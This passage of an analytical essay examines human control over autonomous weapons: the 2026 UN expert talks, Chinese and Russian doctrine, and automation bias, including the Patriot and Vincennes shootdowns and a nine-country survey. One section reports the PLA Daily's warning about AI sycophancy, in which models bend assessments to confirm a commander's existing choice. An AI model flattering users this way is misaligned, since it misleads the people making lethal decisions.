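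In that draft, "context-appropriate" replaced "meaningful". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgment. By the end of 2025, the phrase was in a list of measures in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), which called on states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" across a weapon's life cycle. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had moved the idea from the part on existing legal obligations to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. This change makes it easier for a government that accepts only existing law to resist the duty, because the text presents it as new.

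The same draft included measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias, separately from bias in data. The addition was notable because a person can have formal control and still defer to the machine. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, also described automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control. But the clause called for mitigation only "as much as possible", and a state could meet it with a training course.

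At the last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates disagreed over word order. The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", so that "human" applied only to "judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to link "human" to both nouns. Portugal argued that control must be inherently human. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, the British delegate answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Britain thought it critical that human judgment remain in order to apply the law.

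Pakistan had drawn the plainest distinction between judgment and control a year earlier. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a Korean weekly, summarizes it. Judgment covers whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to act on those judgments by starting or suspending an attack, or by changing its method or target.

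Israel wanted the new order because "human judgment and control", read as one concept, could suggest that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. Singapore objected to a related proposal that would require people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate cited air defense, where a person has no time to intervene. The Red Cross delegate took a middle position, saying that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon but does require people to control the weapon's effects in each attack. This position fits the account of tracking well.

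The group adopted its report by consensus. The official date was 4 September, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. The report requires control and human judgment for compliance with the law, but Russia, the United States and others had secured late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was lost, including references to ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It does not list the clause on automation bias.

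Some of these cuts affect control directly. The June draft had prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its user could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had praised this provision for reflecting the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Israel objected that the law demands only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm, while the United States considered the provision redundant. Austria replied that it had been in the text for a long time without objection. The provision was cut, along with a limit on how many engagements a weapon could carry out by itself.

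The report also describes the weapons it covers as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The chair explained what counts as a "specific group of targets" in the United Nations transcript of the closing day, and that explanation is similar to the Pentagon's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

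The capability test could make the text cover more than its drafters meant. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts covered only components with a functional link to the weapon, while the final wording requires only that they be "operating together". In a network, one sensor may detect a target, a program elsewhere may validate it, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. Under a literal reading, the sensor and the program could then count as parts of an autonomous weapon and need legal review. It is unclear whether states intended this.

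The experts' report went to the treaty's review conference in November, where a majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the final night. "Protocol" became "an instrument", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Russia still rejected the word "negotiate". On the morning of 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to secure a treaty mandate to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

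### An officer who approves everything and can check nothing

Suppose the officer from the earlier example still has to approve 60 recommended strikes an hour, 6 of them wrong, but can no longer check any of them. Her screen shows a location, a confidence score and an approval button. She has no video, no second source and nobody to call. This is close to the second case that Roff and Moyes rejected in 2016.

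She could change the outcomes by refusing some strikes. If she refused one in ten at random, she would block 6 an hour, of which on average 0.6 would be wrong strikes and 5.4 would be right ones. Her refusals would not depend on whether a family was in the building. So the power to refuse satisfies tracking only if the person has some information on which to base a refusal.

Whether the whole system tracks human reasons then depends on the software. If the software responds to vehicle shapes and radio signals but not to signs that civilians are present, tracking fails, and her approval does not help. If the software responds well to those signs, tracking may hold, but it would hold just as well without her.

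Tracing fails if the officer is the only person considered, because she knows that an inquiry will hold her responsible but has no means of understanding what the software can do or where it fails. It could succeed through the commander who chose the system, saw its error rate and set the pace of approvals. On this account, the inquiry should then examine the commander's decision to run the office this way.

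Institutions tend to look first at the officer when assigning blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame and so protect the technology and the organization behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 its speed sensors iced over above the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand after years of automated flight had prepared them badly for it. All 228 people on board died, and much of the public discussion centered on the pilots' errors. Those errors were serious, and the pilots could have recovered the aircraft, at least at first. The approving officer has less control than they had, but she would be easier to blame because her name is recorded beside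 every strike.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) concludes from this that responsibility is meaningful only where there is control. If states accept this principle, they cannot close a gap in responsibility just by having someone sign the form. They have to give that person control or hold someone else accountable.

The official texts differ in how they apply to her case. The arrangement would plausibly be unacceptable under British policy, which ties responsibility to meaningful control, though her superiors could argue that the limits they had set on the software supplied that control. NATO's principles are easier to satisfy on paper, because a human is responsible and the system can be switched off. The French line does not rule the arrangement out, since the software neither rewrites its rules nor acts without command. The United Nations characterization may not cover her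 office either. If the weapon cannot fire until she approves, her approval looks like the "intervention by a human being" that takes a system outside the characterization. Her superiors would then have an incentive to keep her in the loop, whether or not she can affect the decision.

### Is the wording too vague to enforce?

Critics of these texts say that a government could sign any of them without changing anything, and the talks provide good evidence for this. During the September session, Canada's delegate said that the measures of control in the draft were not cumulative obligations, while the Red Cross delegate said that all of them were required. Bangladesh warned that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would turn safeguards into options. On the closing day, Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and should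 not be read as requiring constant direct human control. An investigator trying to show that a state had broken the text would first have to prove that it added something to existing law.

Governments also objected to vagueness selectively. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear, according to Hankyoreh 21. A representative of the University of Nottingham then supplied definitions from AI and robotics. Traceability, for example, meant recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behavior. (Philosophers use "tracing" in a different sense, which requires a person who understands the system.) States dropped the terms anyway. They kept "control", which was much less clearly defined, so imprecision can't have been the only objection. A duty to keep logs can be easier to enforce than a duty to exercise judgment,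 and some governments may have avoided it partly for that reason.

The reply is that precise wording would have prevented agreement. In October 2025, Liu listed the means of ensuring human control among the main disagreements and thought the experts might well fail to reach consensus (*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). They reached it after the chair loosened the wording. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Britain and Russia both welcomed the report, and Russia added that each state should choose its own forms of control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, meeting transcript). Austria, which had wanted far more, still called the result a solid basis for negotiation.

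Vague standards can also work, as "reasonable care" does in the courts. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is "excessive" in relation to the military advantage, and commanders use the rule in planning although it has no numerical threshold. The Red Cross delegate said the draft's measures already left armed forces room to adapt them, because they prescribed no maximum area or duration for an autonomous attack.

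But "excessive" applies to a duty that states accept as binding, and courts can interpret it. "Control and human judgment" has neither advantage so far. Its vagueness would matter less if states attached a few duties that outsiders could check, such as keeping records of what each reviewer saw and how long the reviewer had. An inquiry could then establish that the approving officer had one minute and no video. The experts removed traceability, the closest equivalent in the text, and the review conference left any replacement to a process in which every treaty member has a veto.

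## The commander's final decision: how China and Russia define human authority

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) says that a human commander must make the final decision and answer for it. Russia gives that responsibility to the official who orders a weapon's use. Both governments want each state to choose its own way of keeping humans in control, so the value of these promises depends on which decisions the commander or official actually makes.

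### AI in the command post

Chinese military writers divide modern war into three stages: mechanized warfare, which relied on tanks, ships and aircraft; "informatized" warfare, which relies on networks and precise information; and "intelligentized warfare", which they expect next. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) quotes scholars at the PLA's National Defense University who define intelligentized warfare as warfare "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". China's 2019 defense white paper described it as "on the horizon".

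These writers expect "human-machine collaborative decision-making" to become the normal way to command. Dong Jianmin argues that the battlefield will change faster than a human brain can follow, so commanders who decide without machines will decide too late. Li Minghai would have machines do the computation and people make the decisions that need some artistry. But he also thinks neural networks could make strategic decisions with no human involvement if they advance far enough. The term therefore covers very different arrangements, and Iida found that Chinese writers had not settled on one name for the concept.

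Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science proposed a more exact division of authority between people and AI in 2019. At the strategic level, people would keep control of when to start and stop fighting and of weapons that can cause mass casualties. At the campaign level, which includes planning operations and allocating resources, commanders could hand over part of their authority. At the tactical level, AI would have the central role, and in air, missile and network defense it should hold command authority because people react too slowly. People would still command directly in politically sensitive situations or complex environments.

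Yuan Yun and colleagues classify permission to attack as a tactical decision. A general who decides when the war starts and ends could therefore keep what they describe as final authority while software authorizes many of the individual shots.

### Humans plan and AI executes

On 31 December 2024, PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, published an article favoring a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* describes how machines would analyze data and suggest actions, and commanders would make the final decisions. The article stated that even autonomous missile defenses typically rely on human operators for the final decision. Yuan Yun and colleagues, writing in the same newspaper, had recommended the opposite for missile defense.

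One reason the article gave for keeping people in charge is accountability, because a machine cannot take responsibility for what it does. Unlike the US Air Force's rule based on tolerance for error, this reason doesn't weaken as software improves. But it only shows that someone must answer for the decision, and an officer who approves strikes she cannot check would formally meet that requirement.

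The argument from creativity is that commanders improvise and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within preset limits. This argument depends on what AI can currently do. Three weeks later, PLA Daily printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, in which Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng wrote that large language models could already offer views of their own that were "not without originality". The translated article also describes AI as a possible partner in "tactical imagination".

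The last reason is that nobody can fully see why a model recommends a strike, so a person should guard against its errors. But the commander can't fully see why either, so his decision helps only if he has independent evidence and time to examine it.

The slogan also doesn't specify how detailed the human plan must be. If the plan is to destroy all the air defenses in a valley, the machine that executes it may choose every target.

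### How much weight the Chinese sources bear

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare by June 2024. Outsiders therefore have little Chinese doctrine to compare with the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

China's official statements are brief. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that the defense ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said in March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. He also opposed giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death". These statements carry the government's authority, but they don't explain how to tell whether a weapon is under control. Jiang was also answering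 a question about American military AI, which gave him an opportunity to criticize a rival.

PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and its editors check articles against military and Party positions. Its articles show what the leadership allows officers to argue in public, but they aren't orders. A single article is weak evidence of policy, as the disagreement over missile defense shows.

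Individual theorists' writings are even weaker evidence, though they help show what specialists expect and worry about. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA-affiliated authors wrote only 20 of the 59, and Bresnick does not claim that any of the 59 articles' authors influence policy.

Hu Xiaofeng's views may be more informative because he held the rank of major general and led the design of the first big computer system that the PLA built for wargames. He and Rong treated the authority to fire as a dilemma. Withholding it from a highly capable AI would make the weapon a much weaker deterrent, but granting it would let machines decide who lives. They concluded that AI must stay under human control but did not say who should approve each shot.

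A position that PLA Daily repeats for years is better evidence than one article. Lim (2026) measured this repetition in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, an essay for War on the Rocks. He used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control from more than 145,000 that the newspaper published from January 2018 to June 2026. He then searched their full text for language that explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop."

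He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Over the same period, articles mentioning AI rose 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513. Most of the increase therefore reflects the newspaper's growing interest in AI, but articles affirming the message about commanders also rose as a share of AI coverage, from 4.7 to 6.1 percent.

The method measures how often certain wording appears, and Lim cautions that it is not a close reading of every article. The count might include an author who used "human-in-the-loop" to describe a foreign army. An official newspaper also cannot show what officers privately believe. Lim takes the count as evidence of the institution's commitment to a position, not of its sincerity.

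### The Party's separate reason

The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party, which controls it largely by appointing officers, promoting the ones it trusts and investigating the ones it doesn't. It cannot discipline an algorithm this way. If software decided when to fire, the Party would have to rely on the loyalty of the people who built and maintained it. The Party therefore has a reason to keep decisions with officers even if the software never made a mistake.

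Writers in PLA Daily seldom put the argument this way. In Lim's collection, operational language about commanders and battlefields is well over 20 times as common as language about Party control. He warns against reading too much into this ratio, because professional duty and Party control are not separate in the PLA. A writer who defends the commander's authority may also be protecting the officer corps from political interference.

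The two reasons can also favor different people. Accountability supports leaving the decision with the commander who understands the battle, while Party control supports leaving it with someone the leadership trusts, who may be far from the fighting. In January 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior leaders with substantial operational experience. By August, only Xi and a career discipline inspector remained of the Central Military Commission's seven members.

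Distrust of officers can also lead China's leaders to rely on AI. Lim cites an argument by Bresnick and two colleagues that they may use AI decision support to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. PLA Daily contains almost no support for this idea, but Lim thinks Xi may be betting on it anyway.

If so, the purges could spoil the data that the software needs. An officer who has seen his superiors disappear has a reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness, and a planning program would take in the exaggeration. A program that identifies ships from sensor images would be much less affected. Lim found about 340 articles connecting AI with data quality, but none linking purges and false reporting to bad data for military AI. The newspaper's writers may not see the problem, or they may be unable to print it. In either case, a commander who relied on a planning program fed with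 false reports would still make the final decision, but with bad information.

### When the software agrees with the commander

A commander can also get bad advice because of AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can arise in training when people give higher ratings to answers they agree with. In June 2026 a PLA Daily article called it a "severe threat", as the journalist Liu Zhen reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The PLA Daily article warned that models used for command, intelligence assessment and wargaming could distort their assessments and ignore alternatives to support a choice the user had already made.

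Suppose a commander is 70 percent sure that a truck is a missile launcher. He asks an independent analyst who judges such trucks correctly nine times in ten, whether or not they are launchers. If the analyst agrees, the commander can reasonably be about 95 percent sure. But if he asks a model that always agrees with him, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still be only 70 percent sure. He might mistakenly give the model's agreement as much weight as the analyst's and order the strike.

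This differs from the usual worry about people deferring to machines because the error starts with the commander, and the machine then appears to confirm it. He keeps his formal authority and may feel more in control. His staff could reduce the risk by questioning the model before he states his view, or by asking it for the best case against the strike. But frightened subordinates may flatter him too, so a headquarters that badly needs independent advice may get none from its people or its software.

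### Machines at the front, people in the rear

While official statements emphasize human control, Chinese theorists broadly expect unmanned systems to take the central role in combat. Li Fenglei, who works for a state-owned aerospace company, describes "machine-led warfare", in which people withdraw to the rear to set strategy and command campaigns while machines carry out the tactics. Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao expect humans and machines to go from being master and servant to being partners, with unmanned forces sometimes carrying out missions independently. Iida found wide agreement that machines will take the leading role in combat, but no consensus on how to divide decisions between people and AI.

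The leadership has endorsed part of this program. At the 2022 Party congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", as Jingdong Yuan notes in *China and AI-Military Integration*. The phrase describes forces China wants to build but doesn't specify who approves their attacks.

Suppose a commander in the rear sends out 500 drones, and each finds a target within the same ten minutes. If he has to approve every attack, he has an average of 1.2 seconds for each. He could add officers or slow the drones down, but that would give up some of the advantage theorists expect from large swarms. Otherwise, he can decide only where the swarm goes and what kinds of target it may attack. That would fit "humans plan and AI executes", but if the targets include people, it is hard to reconcile with Jiang's objection to algorithms deciding life and death.

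Technical doubts may keep people involved longer than the theorists forecast. Many of the specialists Bresnick studied feared that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians, attack friendly forces or escalate a conflict.

### China's five criteria for an unacceptable weapon

At the UN talks, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics. It is lethal, it works without human intervention or control throughout the task, and nobody can stop it once it starts. It also kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

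When Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, China insisted that the five features must be taken together (Acheson, 2022, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*). A weapon with only four of them would therefore not be banned.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control during the task | Cannot be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
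|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun with a supervisor and an off-switch | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Radar-hunting munition without a recall link | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No | No |
| Simple anti-personnel landmine | Yes | Yes, once laid | Yes, unless someone clears or disarms it | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical swarm that retrains itself in flight and has no radio link | Yes | Yes, after launch | Yes | No, if it selects targets | Yes |

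None of these weapons meets all five criteria. The landmine comes close, but it cannot learn. The swarm can learn, but it would fall under the ban only if it attacked anyone it found, including the troops who launched it. Armies would want a swarm that could tell enemy vehicles from their own, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The proposal would therefore prohibit almost nothing that armed forces are likely to want and may lawfully use.

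The Chinese delegates interviewed for *China's position on autonomous weapons* did not consider the definition narrow, citing the speed of technological progress. Progress could well produce weapons that learn and act without people, but it is less likely to give armies a reason to build weapons that kill regardless of the target.

China's account of an acceptable weapon is much stricter. The weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control and people must be able to suspend it "at any time". A radar-hunting munition that nobody can recall fails this test, although it can pass the Pentagon's review. China's five criteria for unacceptable weapons don't cover it either, so it fits neither category. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the US military academy at West Point, interprets China's position as permitting weapons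 that do not meet all five criteria if there is "appropriate" human involvement. China could interpret its own rule that way, since the working paper leaves specific measures to each country.

China (2025) did not repeat the criteria in a later working paper, but the Lieber Institute found that China's threshold stayed the same through that year's expert sessions. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Guardian, reports that China was among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol at the November 2026 review conference. A protocol built on the five criteria would place few restrictions on China.

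### Russia accepts control but not a common standard

Russia has also accepted human control in principle. In a 2021 paper, it committed to maintaining control over lethal autonomous weapons however advanced they become. It objects to other states deciding what form that control should take.

In a 2024 paper sent to the UN Secretary-General, the Russian Federation said that each state should choose its own methods of control, which need not be direct. It said these could include limits on targets, area, duration and scale; timely intervention and deactivation; reliability, realistic testing and operator training; and supervision of manufacturing and disposal.

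Only some of these methods let a person influence an attack. A time limit can stop a munition from searching for targets after the commander's information is out of date. Better manufacturing makes a weapon more likely to work as designed, but it doesn't let anyone spare a particular building. The paper sets no minimum combination of methods, so a state could choose mostly methods like better manufacturing and still say that people are in control.

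Russia says that a weapon's control system should allow intervention, including complete deactivation, by "a human operator or the upper-level control system". That wording seems to allow one machine to supervise another.

Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon also leaves room for exceptions, because it covers only fully autonomous unmanned equipment "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. The radar-hunting munition is arguably ordnance, which would put it outside the definition.

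Russia rejects "meaningful human control", arguing that the concept has no general relation to law and politicizes the talks. States can give a new term legal meaning by defining it in a treaty, but Russia sees no need for new restrictions. In June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) also objected to introducing "reliability, explainability and traceability" into discussions of military AI, calling these categories subjective. Yet the same paper lists greater reliability as a way to maintain human control. Russia therefore accepts reliability as a means of control that it chooses for itself, but objects to discussing it as a common requirement.

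Russia is more exact about responsibility. It holds responsible the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use, and says this official should have adequate knowledge of how the weapon works. This is close to the tracing condition for meaningful human control. Cuba objected in 2022 that the state must be held responsible too. Russia replied that its approach did not evade state responsibility, but still placed responsibility on the individual who decides to use the weapon.

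The war in Ukraine shows that real human control can still fail to protect civilians. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes Russian drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which lets the operator steer or abort an attack despite jamming. Russian forces have used these drones to deliberately target civilians. In 2025, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, a 120 percent increase in casualties from 2024. An operator who guides a drone into a civilian's car has all the practical influence that advocates of human control ask for. Preventing such attacks depends on the operator's orders and on whether anyone will punish him for carrying them out.

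## Automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion

The example of the officer with 60 recommendations an hour assumed that she checks each one as carefully as time allows. People who work with automated systems often check less carefully than they could, because the system is usually right. Others reject good advice because they distrust machines or are confident in their own judgment. Either way, someone with full authority and enough time can still have little useful influence on the outcome.

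### Following, missing and rejecting

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to two kinds of error, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. People make errors of commission when they follow the system's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert.

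If targeting software labels a school bus as a missile launcher and an officer approves the strike, she has made an error of commission. If the software finds a real launcher but does not flag the school beside it, and she never looks at the map, she has made an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to prevent because nothing on the screen prompts her to check.

Both errors also occur outside the armed forces. Managers at the British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial contrary evidence, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, did nothing either. The missing warning was only part of the problem, because he had also ignored several alerts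 to keep his hands on the wheel.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake, is rejecting an automated system's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. Sometimes it is best to leave the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

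A bad outcome isn't enough to show that someone was biased. Suppose the software identifies vehicles correctly 95 times in 100, the officer does so 80 times, and she has no other information. She does best by accepting every identification, and she will be wrong 5 times in 100 without having relied on the software too much. She shows automation bias if she doesn't look at a clear photograph of the bus on her desk, or looks at it and believes the software anyway. To diagnose automation bias or algorithm aversion, an investigator needs to know what evidence the person had and how reliable the system was in that kind of situation.

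### Why a more accurate system can produce more bias

Better software does not necessarily improve supervision. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

A likely reason is that checking finds fewer mistakes as the software improves. An officer who checks 60 recommendations a day from software that errs once in 10 finds about six mistakes a day. If the software errs only once in 1,000, she finds one about every 17 days. Checking starts to feel like a waste of time, and she gets less practice at recognizing a mistake.

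If reviewers become less vigilant as software becomes more accurate, this can cancel out the improvement. If the software errs at rate *p* and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, bad recommendations get through at a rate of *p*(1 − *c*). With an error rate of 10 percent and reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors, 20 bad recommendations in every 1,000 get through. If the error rate falls to 4 percent but the reviewers relax and catch only 40 percent of the errors, 24 get through. At an error rate of 1 percent, only 10 get through even if nobody checks. So a more accurate system can increase automation bias and still do less harm overall, but harm may rise at intermediate levels of accuracy.

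A commander who applies the Air Force's rule about tolerance for error therefore needs a current figure for the share of errors that reviewers catch. A figure from tests of an older, worse version of the system will probably be too high.

An average error rate also doesn't show when the errors occur. Software that is right 999 times in 1,000 on ordinary days may be wrong half the time when radars interfere with each other or an enemy uses decoys. People who learn to trust the software on ordinary days then keep trusting it when they have the least reason to, and something similar happened in the US Army.

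### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an air-defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's authorization to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army came to trust the automatic mode too much.

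Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to misidentify something, and the Army's early guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War.

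Experts dispute how well Patriot performed against the Scuds, but the Army left the war very confident in it. The Army then reduced the crews' experience and training. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Hawley had urged caution, without success, in an unpublished 1992 paper that summarized the research on people and automation.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Hawley counts 11 engagements, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft. In the first shootdown, the system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew made an error of commission by accepting this classification and firing in self-defense, as the rules allowed.

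Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F-18.

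The F-18 case fits the usual picture of automation bias less well. The tactical director believed a false track was real but had not decided to shoot at it. Because of how the new check worked with the automatic mode, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

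After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the crews from firing without specific authorization, even in self-defense. Crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask for it. Distrust was reasonable after two such mistakes in 11 engagements, but the restriction could have left troops undefended if Iraq had fired more missiles.

### The Navy's habits and the *Vincennes*

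The Navy's Aegis ship-defense system has much the same range of modes as Patriot, from manual identification to automatic firing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two systems because the services used them so differently. Army training emphasized rote drills, and Patriot operators learned to react quickly and trust the system. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a training manual, the Navy warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty and advised crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact.

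The comparison makes it plausible that doctrine and training can make people more or less willing to rely on a machine, but it covers only two services, with different missions. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner. That disaster may have prompted some of the manual's caution, so the manual is poor evidence of how the *Vincennes* crew had trained.

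On July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) indicates that the sensor data were accurate, but that the ship's Aegis system could not identify types of aircraft and nobody had advertised that it could. People had to decide what the aircraft was. The report supports a narrower claim than the one often drawn from the case, that people rejected a machine that was right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, for example, write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not seem to recognize this.

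The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The sailor checking its identification signal had set the equipment to the area of the airport, and the equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically. It may have picked up another aircraft's signal, of a type the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The sailor announced an F-14, but one officer suggested that it could be a commercial flight. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another sailor reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Three others also believed this, but the recorded data showed that the airliner was climbing.

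Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first repeated the mistake in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he described the plane as diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. Crowe later judged that the false altitude report probably didn't determine the captain's decision, given everything else that made the aircraft look hostile.

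"Algorithm aversion" is therefore a doubtful label for what happened. There is no sign that anyone read the altitude correctly and decided that Aegis was wrong. The crew misread accurate data under extreme stress, with less than five minutes to decide. They also believed a misleading electronic signal, which is closer to automation bias.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

Accidents are rare and have many causes, so researchers also study these errors in experiments. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Horowitz also led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive.

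Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile, using a guide to features such as the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten real rounds that followed, parts of the aircraft were hidden and participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice that the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

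Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least AI background changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most.

They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

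The evidence that knowledgeable people rely on AI appropriately is fairly weak, because the main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A switching rate of 16 percent could therefore mean good judgment or too much distrust. About three-quarters of the participants also scored below 0.32 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI background, so the estimate for the top of the scale depends on few people. Among participants with little confidence in their own ability, however, those who knew more about AI made better use of its corrections, and accuracy rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased.

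Calling these participants biased is also problematic. In practice, they got an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of 5 right, hardly better than guessing. It is sensible for someone who can't do a task to accept advice from an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

### West Point cadets and civilians

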